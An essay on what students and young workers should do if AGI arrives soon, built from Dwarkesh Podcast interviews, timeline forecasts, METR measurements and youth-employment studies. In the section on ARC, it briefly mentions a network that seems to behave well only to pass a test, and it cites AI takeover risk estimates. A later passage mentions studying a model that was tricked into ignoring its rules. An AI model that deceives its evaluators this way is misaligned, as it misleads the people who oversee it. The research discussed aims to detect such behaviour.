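# What should young people do if AGI is near? The answers given on the Dwarkesh Podcast

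## The question, who was asked it, and Patel's own answer

The Dwarkesh Podcast is a series of long interviews, many about artificial intelligence (AI), by Dwarkesh Patel, who started it as a computer science student. His guests have included the heads of the largest AI companies and many of their researchers. Many of these people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within years. AGI means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do it. A person's "timelines" are their estimate of how many years remain until then. Twice in the spring of 2025, somebody on the show asked what a student or a young worker should do if timelines are short.

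Short timelines upset ordinary career planning because education pays off slowly. A student gives up about four years of full-time wages, plus tuition, to build human capital, the earning power of a person's skills and knowledge. In return, they earn higher pay over a working life of perhaps 40 years. If we ignore tuition and interest, a degree breaks even when it raises yearly pay by four years' wages divided by the number of years the advantage lasts. That is a 10% raise if the advantage lasts 40 years, and an 80% raise if AI erases it after five.

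The advantage won't necessarily disappear. Skills that complement AI become more valuable as it gets cheaper or better, while skills that AI can substitute for lose value. A student has to pick a subject years before anyone can be sure which kind of skill it teaches. In *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene*, a talk for CBMM, a research centre at MIT, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that anyone who expects AI to transform the world should let that expectation affect their career decisions, but it is harder to say in which direction.

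### How the question was put

The first exchange was in March 2025, in Patel's *AMA* ("ask me anything") episode, where he answered questions from two friends, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. Both are researchers at Anthropic, one of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (OpenAI and Google DeepMind are others). Bricken read out a question from a listener, who asked Patel to imagine a 17-year-old brother or nephew just starting college: "What would you recommend he study, given your AGI timelines?"

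Two months later, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Patel put the question to his friends Douglas and Bricken. They had just argued that AI could automate white-collar work within about five years even if nobody improved the algorithms any further. Patel asked what, if they were right, they would advise "somebody early in their career, or a student in college" to plan on doing. Douglas recommended technical depth, as he had to the listener who wanted a subject to study. He thinks people will need it to direct AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task of many steps with little supervision) and so gain leverage, the amount one person can get done with AI's help. Bricken advised learning with AI tools and treating past specialisation as a sunk cost.

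Patel asked other guests narrower questions. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner — 2027 AGI, China/US super-intelligence race, & the return of history* (2024), he asked Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, why starting an investment firm made sense for someone who expected AGI in a few years. Aschenbrenner did recommend that college students seek out courses with great professors, but he was reminiscing about Columbia, not discussing AGI. *Carl Shulman (Pt 1) — Intelligence explosion, primate evolution, robot doublings, & alignment* (2023) has chapters on topics ranging from AI that improves AI to AI takeover, but none on careers. Shulman and Paul Christiano, another 2023 guest, are relevant here for their remarks on AI research and on alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

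The show has come close to the question several times since May 2025. The October 2025 interview with Andrej Karpathy included a section on the future of education (*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*). When Patel interviewed the mathematician Terence Tao in March 2026, one chapter was titled "Human-AI hybrids will dominate math for a lot longer", a mildly encouraging claim for mathematics students. In June 2026, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, ended by discussing why learning will still depend on human curation. The podcast's listings from 11 August to 13 November 2026 include chapters on chip factories, conquistadors and runaway AI agents, but none with career advice as its heading (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), though a guest may well have touched on it while discussing something else. The most direct answers date from the spring of 2025, when Patel's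 timelines were much longer than they are now.

### How far Patel's timelines have moved

On 2 June 2025, within weeks of the second exchange, Patel published "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner" on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. In an interview about his 2025 book on the Limitless Podcast, he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. His main reason for doubt was that the models lacked basic abilities to learn, which limited their usefulness in a real job. As late as August 2026, in his notes to an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described himself as historically sceptical that AI would rapidly speed up its own development, because he expected shortages of computing power and data from human experts to hold it back.

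Patel later changed his mind, writing on 13 November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he now expects superintelligence by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. By this he means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Earlier in the year, he would have put it "at least the better part of a decade" away. Progress in mathematics was much of the reason for the change. In 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel thinks AI research is full of problems like the ones AI did so well on in mathematics, which are well defined and have results a computer can check. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he stood by the forecast but granted that today's systems are "worse than humans at almost everything"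 and cannot, for example, replace his video editor.

For a student, the size of this shift matters more than the new date. The listener's 17-year-old would have enrolled in the autumn of 2025 and would graduate in 2029. Before the end of the student's third semester, Patel had moved his forecast for superintelligence from around the mid-2030s to a date that may fall before he graduates. If the student had chosen a major to fit the earlier forecast, he would now have to choose again. Superintelligence is also a higher bar than AGI, so the 2040 and 2030 figures are even further apart than they look.

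He could not get a firmer number by asking other people either. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) introduced two guests who disagree about the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil puts it at around 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, when the student would be 32.

### Try things, start a blog, distrust advice

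Patel first told the listener, half joking, to become a podcaster, since that job would probably still be around. His serious answer was that careers are very hard to plan at any time and harder still with AI on the way, so a young person should "try things, do things". He never named a subject, and he called his own advice banal and vague. In college he had read the advice of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people choose careers that do good, and in retrospect he found that sort of thing "all mostly useless". He had started the podcast to find out what he wanted to do, not thinking it would become his job.

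Patel tells young people who ask him what to do with their lives to start a blog and become "the Matt Levine of AI", after the columnist who explains finance to a large readership. He thinks that niche is empty. He argues that three months of blogging on the side is a small commitment, and that most people give up before they learn whether they are any good. He suggests starting with book reviews or interviews, because they give a beginner something to react to and don't require a grand theory. He also advises people who want to work on AI to move to San Francisco.

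His evidence is a conversation with a famous blogger, whom he does not name. Patel asked how often the man discovers a talented unknown blogger, and how long the rest of the world takes to catch up. The blogger said maybe once a year, and maybe a week. Patel concludes that the market for good writing is very efficient and that slow audience growth is mostly an illusion. He says his own show grew over the years because he got better at it. He also points to Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, which everyone in AI seemed to be discussing within days, although Aschenbrenner had not spent years building a readership.

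I doubt very much can rest on the blogger's two numbers.

They measure how often one reader notices a new writer and how fast word spreads after that. But a 17-year-old needs to know how likely he is to write something good enough, and how likely someone influential is to see it if he does. The blogger's estimate leaves out writers he never came across, so it cannot show that good work rarely goes unread. One discovery a year is also a poor basis for a livelihood, however many people are trying.

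Some of what Patel said later in the episode is also hard to reconcile with an efficient market. He thinks creators underrate distribution, and he credits YouTube Shorts, clips of a minute or so, with at least half of his podcast's growth. When he needed a general manager, he searched for a year and received nearly 1,000 applications, then hired Bricken's childhood best friend, who came to him through the friendship. That hire counts in favour of moving to San Francisco, where such friendships form, and against the idea that talent gets noticed wherever it is.

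Patel recognizes that his own career is a doubtful model. He has called his path "incredibly contingent", and one of his friends compares him to a country bumpkin who won the lottery and now urges everybody to buy scratch cards. Patel told Aschenbrenner that he came from India as a child and lived in the United States as a dependent on his father's work visa. At 21 he would have lost his place in the queue for permanent residence, but the pandemic sped the queue up and his green card arrived a few months before that birthday. Without it he expected to spend his life as a "code monkey", because he could not have founded a company or made a podcast. After he graduated, a grant of about $20,000 from the Future Fund, a foundation where Aschenbrenner worked, supported him for about six months. More than once he was about to quit when something like praise from Jeff Bezos on Twitter kept him going.

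So "try things" requires the legal right to work for oneself and enough money to live on for some months. Patel also had a computer science degree to fall back on, and in the May 2025 episode he recalled that his actual plan after college was an AI start-up, with the podcast as a way in. These objections have little force against a blog written alongside a degree, since it costs little money and even a small success can bring useful acquaintances (a single post about China got Patel a network of people who know the country). The evidence for blogging instead of getting a degree is mostly the people for whom it worked. Patel's new timelines also make that gamble harder, because by his own account he took years to get good, and on his current forecast there may be only three or four years left.

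### Todd's case for planning anyway

The advice that Patel dismissed has since changed. On 26 May 2026, Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* introduced the new edition of the 80,000 Hours book as fully rewritten for the AI era. Its author, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd, explained his approach to his colleague Zershaaneh Qureshi (2026) on the organisation's podcast. Todd agrees with Patel that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and takes this as a reason to plan for several dates at once. He sketches three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a decades-long plateau in AI progress.

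How much weight to put on each depends partly on career stage. A senior official has influence now and may lose it, whereas a new graduate has little influence yet and more to gain from building skills first. So not everyone has to bet on the shortest timeline. SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026) adds Todd's "ABZ" framework: a preferred plan, some nearby alternatives and a fallback in case everything goes wrong. Todd thinks the one durable move is to keep shifting to whatever bottleneck AI cannot yet clear.

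Todd told Qureshi to look for work that AI will struggle to automate fully, such as messy judgement calls and dealing with people, and for work that makes AI systems more useful, such as reviewing the code they write. But he first considers what a skill earns today. He says a college student who could become a consultant should not retrain as a plumber, because the pay gap is wide and may take a long time to close. That student should look for white-collar jobs that rely on social or management skills. In his view, AI is reason enough to choose a trade only for someone already torn between a trade and college.

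This rests on a claim about partial automation, which Todd says often raises pay and employment at first. He gives the example of radiologists. People have long predicted that AI would replace them, yet there are more of them than before, and in the United States they earn around $500,000 a year. Todd explains that they spend only about a third of their time on images. Even if software did that part for free, each radiologist could handle at most 50% more cases, and the hospital would still need someone to do the rest of the work. These gains can end, as they did for bank tellers. Cash machines halved the staff a branch needed, but banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers rose for 20 years until smartphones moved banking online.

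These cases are decent evidence about the years before AGI but much weaker evidence about the years after it, since AGI by definition takes over the remaining two-thirds of the radiologist's job, or at least the intellectual part. Todd concedes that the long run is uncertain, and cites a model by the research group Epoch AI in which wages rise tenfold even after full AGI and then crash some years later.

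Patel and Todd disagree less than "mostly useless" suggests. Patel was judging an older body of advice, and he was one reader who then got lucky. Todd's habit of moving on to the next bottleneck is itself a way of trying things. Todd is selling a book, and his organisation wants people to work on the risks of AI, so its advice serves that cause as well as the reader. Unlike Patel, he offers help for a student who cannot risk a failed experiment. But in the 2029 scenario, the listener's 17-year-old graduates in the year AGI arrives, and a plan to build skills slowly does little for him. Todd advises people who take that scenario seriously to move into work on AI risk within months, through a short course, a portfolio project and a fellowship.

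## Study a technical field and learn to direct AI

Douglas is more hopeful about the student who graduates in 2029. In the March 2025 episode, he told Patel that deep technical knowledge would "absolutely" still matter in four years. He based this on a forecast of what technical work will involve by then.

### From a pairing session to a company

Douglas bases his forecast on what programmers were telling him in early 2025, which was that AI made them twice as fast, or five times as fast in a programming language they were new to. He expects each person's leverage to keep growing by a large factor every year, and he describes this growth as a series of promotions. At first a person works alongside one model. Then they manage a small team of AIs, and later something like a division or a company. Eventually they have no attention left to supervise more AI labour, a limit Douglas calls "management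 bandwidth".

An invented example shows why technical knowledge would matter at that point. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week, and each job she gives to an agent takes her one hour to specify and check, where doing it herself would have taken 27. If the agents get half the jobs right, she ends the week with 20 finished jobs, or 540 hours of work, about what 13 or 14 engineers produce. She can only use those 20 if she knows the field well enough to tell which jobs are right. If she knows it well enough to check a job in half the time, or to write instructions that fail less often, her output rises further.

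Expertise is worth less in fields where a computer can check the work, which is a problem for Douglas's list of subjects. In May 2025 he told Patel that students should study biology, computer science and physics. Earlier in that episode he said that AI improved fastest at software because code is so easy to verify by compiling it and running tests. He also said that the time a cell takes to grow will partly limit AI's progress in biology, while mathematics has no similar limit. Douglas did not rank his three subjects, but his reasoning implies that AI should master computer science first, and biology looks safer.

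Patel agreed with Douglas about leverage and said it was "not just cope". He said models lacked the long-term coherence needed to build a company, and that even renting an office is complicated. He guessed that people who know the context of a particular sector would be in a good position, because little of that context exists as data. That seems to me a better argument for learning how an industry works than for taking a physics degree.

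### Learning with AI from the start

When Patel objected that three sciences were a lot to study, Douglas replied that everyone now has an "infinite perfect tutor". Bricken also wants students to learn fundamentals and useful mental models, but "top-down" and with AI from the beginning. He distrusts any subject that puts memorizing facts ahead of ways of thinking. He expects students who always work with AI to get a sense of what it does well and badly.

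Bricken advises people who already have a way of working to be "lazier", by looking for tedious parts of their work that an AI could do better and trying it on them. He thinks many people underrate the models because they never write a full prompt, give a few examples or connect the right tools. He and Douglas don't entirely agree about which subjects to study, however. Bricken was slightly annoyed with a talented friend who was interested in AI but had gone into biology.

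Experiments give more support to the claim that AI can tutor students well than to the claim that it makes them lazy. Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, taught 194 Harvard physics students one lesson in class and another with an AI tutor. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The researchers had designed the tutor to lead students through a problem one step at a time. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave some of nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice. Those students did 48% better in practice than classmates without a chatbot, but 17% worse in a later exam where they couldn't use it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

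*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied work closer to what Douglas has in mind. In the study, 52 programmers had to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted half did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations kept more of what they learned than those who just had it write the code.

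These experiments were short, and Bastani's used a 2023 model. The gap in Shen and Tamkin's quiz was widest on debugging, a skill people need to catch an agent's mistakes. That is a reason to doubt the objection that exams without AI measure skills nobody will need. Students who follow Bricken's advice should give AI the work they already understand and ask it to explain the rest.

### Preparing for a range of worlds

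Douglas quoted Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who says he is still useful among a hundred thousand general intelligences (his employees) because he directs them. Douglas expects many people to direct AIs in the same way "for a fair while", but not forever. He therefore told students to prepare for a spectrum of possible worlds. If AI outcompetes everyone at everything, "it doesn't matter what you do", but in all the other worlds it matters a lot. So it makes sense for students to plan for the other worlds, however likely the first one is.

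This works only if no choice a person makes now would help them in a world where AI replaces them. Suppose a student can either study or save, with these invented payoffs.

| | People stay useful | AI replaces them |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 10 | 0 |
| Save | 6 | 4 |

If *p* is the chance of replacement, studying is worth 10(1 − *p*) on average and saving is worth 6(1 − *p*) + 4*p*, or 6 − 2*p*. Studying is worth more only if *p* is below one half. At a 30% chance of replacement, studying is worth 7 and saving 5.4. At 70%, studying is worth 3 and saving 4.6. Douglas's argument amounts to changing the value of saving if you are replaced from 4 to 0, which makes studying worth more whenever *p* is below 1. If savings instead grew very valuable once AI did all the work, and the 4 became a 12, studying would be worth more only if *p* was below a quarter.

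Manual skill, like savings, might keep its value. Douglas and Bricken had just imagined about a decade in which AI does all the desk work while robots lag behind, so that the most valuable thing a person can do is "be amazing robots". Patel thought wages might rise during that period, since manual work would complement very valuable AI labour. Douglas expects robotics to catch up once there is enough data on how people move, but an electrician might earn more than a physicist for the whole decade, which is a quarter of a working life.

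Some forecasters would now put *p* well above one half for anyone planning to do AI research. In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. AI could take longer to reach that point in other occupations.

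The timing of replacement matters as much as its probability. The invented payoffs treat replacement as all or nothing, but *p* should be the chance that it happens before the degree has paid for itself.

### Four years at METR's pace

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the measurements that come closest to testing Douglas's forecasts. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, when Douglas made his four-year claim.

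That May he also predicted that within a year software agents would do close to a full day of a junior engineer's work. He was about right. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, as around 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had measured horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Four more years at that pace would bring about 13 doublings, which would multiply the horizon roughly 10,000-fold to 270,000 hours, or 135 years of one person's full-time work. Even by March 2029, when Douglas's four years end, the horizon would be about three working years.

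Jobs of that size fit his picture of one person commanding a company, but they fit less well with the idea that the person's attention is the bottleneck. A system that can complete a project requiring 135 years of work must already be dividing up the work and checking the parts. Douglas mentioned that AIs might manage other AIs, but treated this as an extreme case. If the trend holds, AIs will be doing this by the time a student who starts college now graduates.

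It may well not hold. METR's original data, covering 2019 to 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would grow a little over 100-fold in four years, and the longest job would take about a year and a half. METR (2026) warned in January that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes, and that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026. In March she thought that forecast was much too conservative, but November's figure of 27 hours, though based on different tasks, is close to it.

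Errors in the human times have a modest effect on METR's trend. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, or a little over four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although he could not test the effect of METR using stronger people for the harder tasks. Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

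For a student, the kind of task matters more than any of this. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and cautioned that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. METR has begun to test models on such work. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

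A 50% success rate is also far too low for unsupervised work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on the tasks that OpenAI's staff give their agents. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data for the same models. Some of that gap may come from tasks nobody could have done, an objection Naam discusses. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

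So in late 2026, the supervisor Douglas describes still has plenty to do. The agents lack judgement about what is worth doing and whether it has been done well, but a student can pass many technical courses without practising either kind of judgement. An open-ended project is better preparation than another set of problems with known answers.

### Young workers since 2022

In March 2025, Patel raised the concern that AI might speed up experienced people, who have years of tacit knowledge, while making it much harder for newcomers to get started. Douglas replied that Anthropic still looked for the same things when hiring, but that doesn't really answer the concern, because Anthropic is only one employer and an unusual one.

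The best American data largely match what Patel feared. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or assist. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, up from 15% a year earlier.

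Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and overall employment grew. Firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them at a higher rate. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This is encouraging for Douglas's idea that directing AI will pay, but so far the gains have gone to people who already know the job.

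Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Employment in exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data. Young workers' employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the difference to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, which could be due to chance. Education might explain the gap instead of AI, or AI might be reducing employment most in occupations with many graduates, because colleges largely teach the written knowledge that models have learned.

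Iscenko and Millet (2026) agree that young workers in these fields are struggling but think the diagnosis is wrong. They were responding to an earlier version of the study. The gap has since widened, long after interest rates peaked, which makes high borrowing costs alone a less convincing explanation but doesn't rule out other causes.

The French evidence is similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post, that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can do or assist the tasks. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as would be expected based on other firms. A Statistics Canada study, which Head Topics reported in November 2026,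 found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada fell in jobs with little exposure to AI as well.

Much also depends on demand. If the hypothetical engineer does the work of 13 or 14 people, her colleagues will keep their jobs only if customers want 13 or 14 times as much of what they make. Otherwise, her firm can manage with fewer engineers, and the cheapest way to reduce their number is to stop hiring graduates.

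A student who takes Douglas's advice therefore needs to gain experience before an employer offers it. Engineers have traditionally learned to judge other people's work by having their own corrected for a few years, in junior jobs that are now harder to get. During the degree, a student could get some of that correction from a research project with a demanding supervisor, or from regular contributions to open-source software whose maintainers reject bad code.

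## Do AI research or join a lab

Young people can also do research to get the kind of feedback on their mistakes that junior jobs used to provide. Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, both guests of Patel's in 2023, talked about what it is like to work as an AI researcher, though only Christiano was speaking to students.

### Shulman's working habits

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Patel asked Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of AI, what a day in his life looked like. Shulman said he reads a lot and does arithmetic early. If someone mentions diminishing returns to research, he asks how much the output grows each time the input doubles. To find out which catastrophes could threaten humanity, he went through the major scientific fields, and then the industries in official US statistics, and listed the candidates in a spreadsheet. Most turned out to be implausible as threats to humanity. Losing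 every honey bee, for example, would reduce the food supply only slightly. Nuclear war, biological weapons and AI were more plausible.

He thinks questions like this go unanswered because no academic field is responsible for assembling what science knows about them. He has spent much of his career doing basic analysis that nobody else had done. He also recommended textbooks and the leading papers of past eras over the news cycle, but Patel had asked how to get more out of his own interviews, not what young people should do.

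A student can copy these habits more easily than Shulman's career. He calls his path "very weird", and it included work with Open Philanthropy, a foundation that, unlike most employers, was willing to pay for broad investigations.

### Christiano's pitch

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. In the autumn 2023 episode *Paul Christiano*, Patel invited him to pitch ARC's main project to graduate students in mathematics and computer science.

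The project starts from a kind of reasoning that mathematicians already use informally, in which they treat things as independent until they notice a connection, and then revise their estimate. For example, about one number in 14 near one million is prime. If primes fell at random, the chance that a number and the number two above it are both prime would be about one in 190. But if one of the pair is odd, so is the other, which doubles the chance to one in 95. Allowing for divisibility by 3 lowers it to one in 127, and further corrections bring it to about one in 145.

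Christiano wanted exact rules for this "presumption of independence". He was looking for a procedure that could combine several informal arguments, even conflicting ones, into a single best guess. He hoped to use it on neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, which get their behaviour from training rather than from instructions a person wrote. If researchers could explain why a network behaves well in training, they might notice when it later appears to behave well for a different reason, such as to pass a test.

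He told interested students to start with ARC's paper on formalizing the presumption of independence, which describes what the procedure would have to do, and then try to build it, ideally by a different route from ARC's. Four people were working on it full time, but they had put in only about three years of work between them, so he thought a newcomer with a fresh approach might still make progress within months.

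Christiano spent about as much of the pitch on warnings as on attractions. He said a student's adviser would ask what they were going to prove in the next two years, and there was a good chance the answer was nothing. He thought the project was probably a fine choice in theoretical computer science but "a terrible career move" in other fields, because it was so hard relative to the impact it would have on them. Mathematicians, for instance, mostly care about proofs. Christiano said he might well spend half his time on the problem for five years even if he didn't care about alignment, but only if he had the career safety to do so, which most students don't have.

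### Three years later

The warning about two years was fair. An ARC researcher who first came as an intern in 2022 wrote that progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen there, so a student who started in late 2023 could have worked on ARC's research for more than a year before progress sped up.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), published in May with Christiano as a senior author, was a clear success. The usual way to find a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. ARC's method instead calculates how averages, spreads and subtler statistics change from one layer to the next. For a network *n* units wide with a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² to get within an error of ε. ARC's best method takes time proportional to *n*/ε² when ε is small enough.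 In tests on networks 256 units wide, it sometimes beat sampling by a factor of more than 100.

These were mainly untrained networks with random weights. In 2023 Christiano had called such networks "pretty uninteresting", because they do so little that needs explaining. Trained networks are much harder. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center admits that they do not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find the structure in a trained network and use it to improve an estimate.

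Christiano himself left for government. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* describes him as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where his job was to test frontier models. He returned to run ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and says that if the approach fails, they may well know within 6 to 12 months. He still thinks this is an exceptional bet, because he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

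Christiano took a long gamble on theory without ruining his career, but he had already made his reputation at OpenAI. Beginners can now try the work more easily, because the Alignment Research Center has set up a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks. Contestants get a score, which his original problem could not offer, but AI agents are best at problems with a score.

### "Directly to us"

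By 2025, Douglas and Bricken were recommending a faster way in. Douglas told Patel that the one piece of career advice he trusted was to get close to the frontier. He said the problems are "remarkably obvious" from there but very difficult to see from further away. He thinks deep study of a technical subject can get a person that close, which fits his argument about leverage.

Bricken worries more about people who rule themselves out. In May 2025 he told Patel that some of his colleagues at Anthropic had come from totally different fields and hadn't let their previous careers stop them. He said nobody needs permission "from some abstract entity" to apply and contribute.

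Patel asked what open problem a would-be researcher could work on to impress people. Douglas suggested studying reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Researchers did not know whether this training gives a model new abilities or mainly helps it find answers it could already reach with enough attempts. Bricken proposed projects in interpretability, the study of what a network is computing internally. For example, a student could take a model that someone has tricked into ignoring its rules and check whether researchers have already identified the features active inside it.

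Douglas also recommended performance engineering, which means making models run fast on particular chips. He thought that anyone who wrote an extremely efficient version of a transformer, the standard design for language models, would very likely get a job offer. The work also teaches the engineer how models behave in practice, and one of the people whose thinking about model design he most admired had started in performance engineering.

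For those who wanted a programme or a job, Bricken recommended MATS, which pairs newcomers with mentors in AI safety. He also suggested the Anthropic Fellows Program, Goodfire, an interpretability company in which Anthropic had invested, and Anthropic itself ("just apply directly to us"). Patel joked that Bricken and his colleagues were trying to get their equity up. Bricken did have a conflict of interest, since three of his four suggestions were Anthropic, its fellowship and a company it partly owned. This matters less for the advice about open problems, because researchers at any lab can read a good paper on them.

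### How Google and Anthropic found them

In 2024, Douglas and Bricken told Patel how they got into AI research. Douglas studied robotics, failed to get into the graduate programmes he wanted and became a consultant at McKinsey. While working there, he did his own research from 10pm to 2am almost every night and for six to eight hours each weekend day. Google gave him free computing time through a grant programme. James Bradbury, then an engineer at Google, noticed the questions Douglas was asking online and was surprised, because he thought he already knew everyone in the world who was asking such questions. Google hired Douglas partly to see what would happen if it paired an enthusiast with some of its best engineers.

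Bricken was admitted to graduate school to apply machine learning to protein design, then drifted into computational neuroscience. At a conference, he joined a group conversation and mentioned his work to Tristan Hume of Anthropic, whose team was working on something similar. Bricken shared drafts of his next paper with Hume, became his resident (a kind of trainee) and then got a permanent job. Anthropic's interpretability team had five people when he joined.

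Douglas said that labs look for initiative and one piece of world-class work. His favourite example is Andy Jones, who lacked a typical academic background and wrote a paper on how AI performance at board games improves with computing power. The research needed few resources, and as Douglas understands it, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to hire Jones as soon as the paper came out. Everyone still goes through the ordinary interviews, and Bricken said that some people who seem great turn out to be unable to code.

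Both men credit luck, and Bricken also credits a safety net that let him take risks. Their stories show that labs sometimes hire outsiders, but not how often, because Patel did not interview the consultants who also worked until 2am but never heard from a lab. Both men also entered the field when it was small and few people were asking the right questions, and far more people are asking them now.

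### Places and odds

MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and its *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announcement describes a move to three cohorts a year. If all three were as large as the summer 2026 cohort, there would be 360 places a year. American universities alone award more than 100,000 bachelor's degrees in computer science a year, or around 300 for every place.

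For summer 2027, MATS offers those who get in a $19,200 stipend, free housing and food, and $24,000 for computing. Applications open on 17 December. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. That figure may be too high if it comes from alumni surveys, because *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that the 2025 survey was voluntary and drew mostly engaged and successful people. MATS also picks applicants who were likely to do well anyway.

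Anthropic's programme started smaller. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts the first cohort at 10 to 15 people. The *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research* announcement says that more than 40% of them, perhaps half a dozen people, joined the company full time. Anthropic now runs several four-month cohorts a year. In a 2026 job listing, it says that 25–50% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer, but it doesn't guarantee one. Fellows must have the right to work full time in the United States, Britain or Canada, or obtain it themselves, so some of them need a government's permission to take part.

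These programmes have more places than when Bricken recommended them, but a student should still apply as they would to a very selective university, with a backup plan. A research project that strengthens the application is worth doing even if the application fails, because other employers can read it too.

### What the agents have taken over

The fellowships could keep growing while the work they prepare people for changes. In the November 2026 report that gave a 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours, OpenAI put its agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring a training run is the sort of task a lab might give a newcomer. OpenAI said in September that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", and it is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when the listener's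 17-year-old would be in his third year of college.

As a result, some of the 2025 advice is out of date. In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization tasks. Douglas recommended writing a very fast transformer, but that is now weaker proof of talent because an employer can't easily tell how much of the work the applicant did. The job itself seems harder to automate than the work sample, since OpenAI's agents did so poorly on serving code.

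Working at or near a frontier lab, however, has become better advice. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. A MATS fellow's computing budget for a whole summer would cover ten days of that. A student working alone can still have good ideas, but can test far fewer of them than a lab researcher can.

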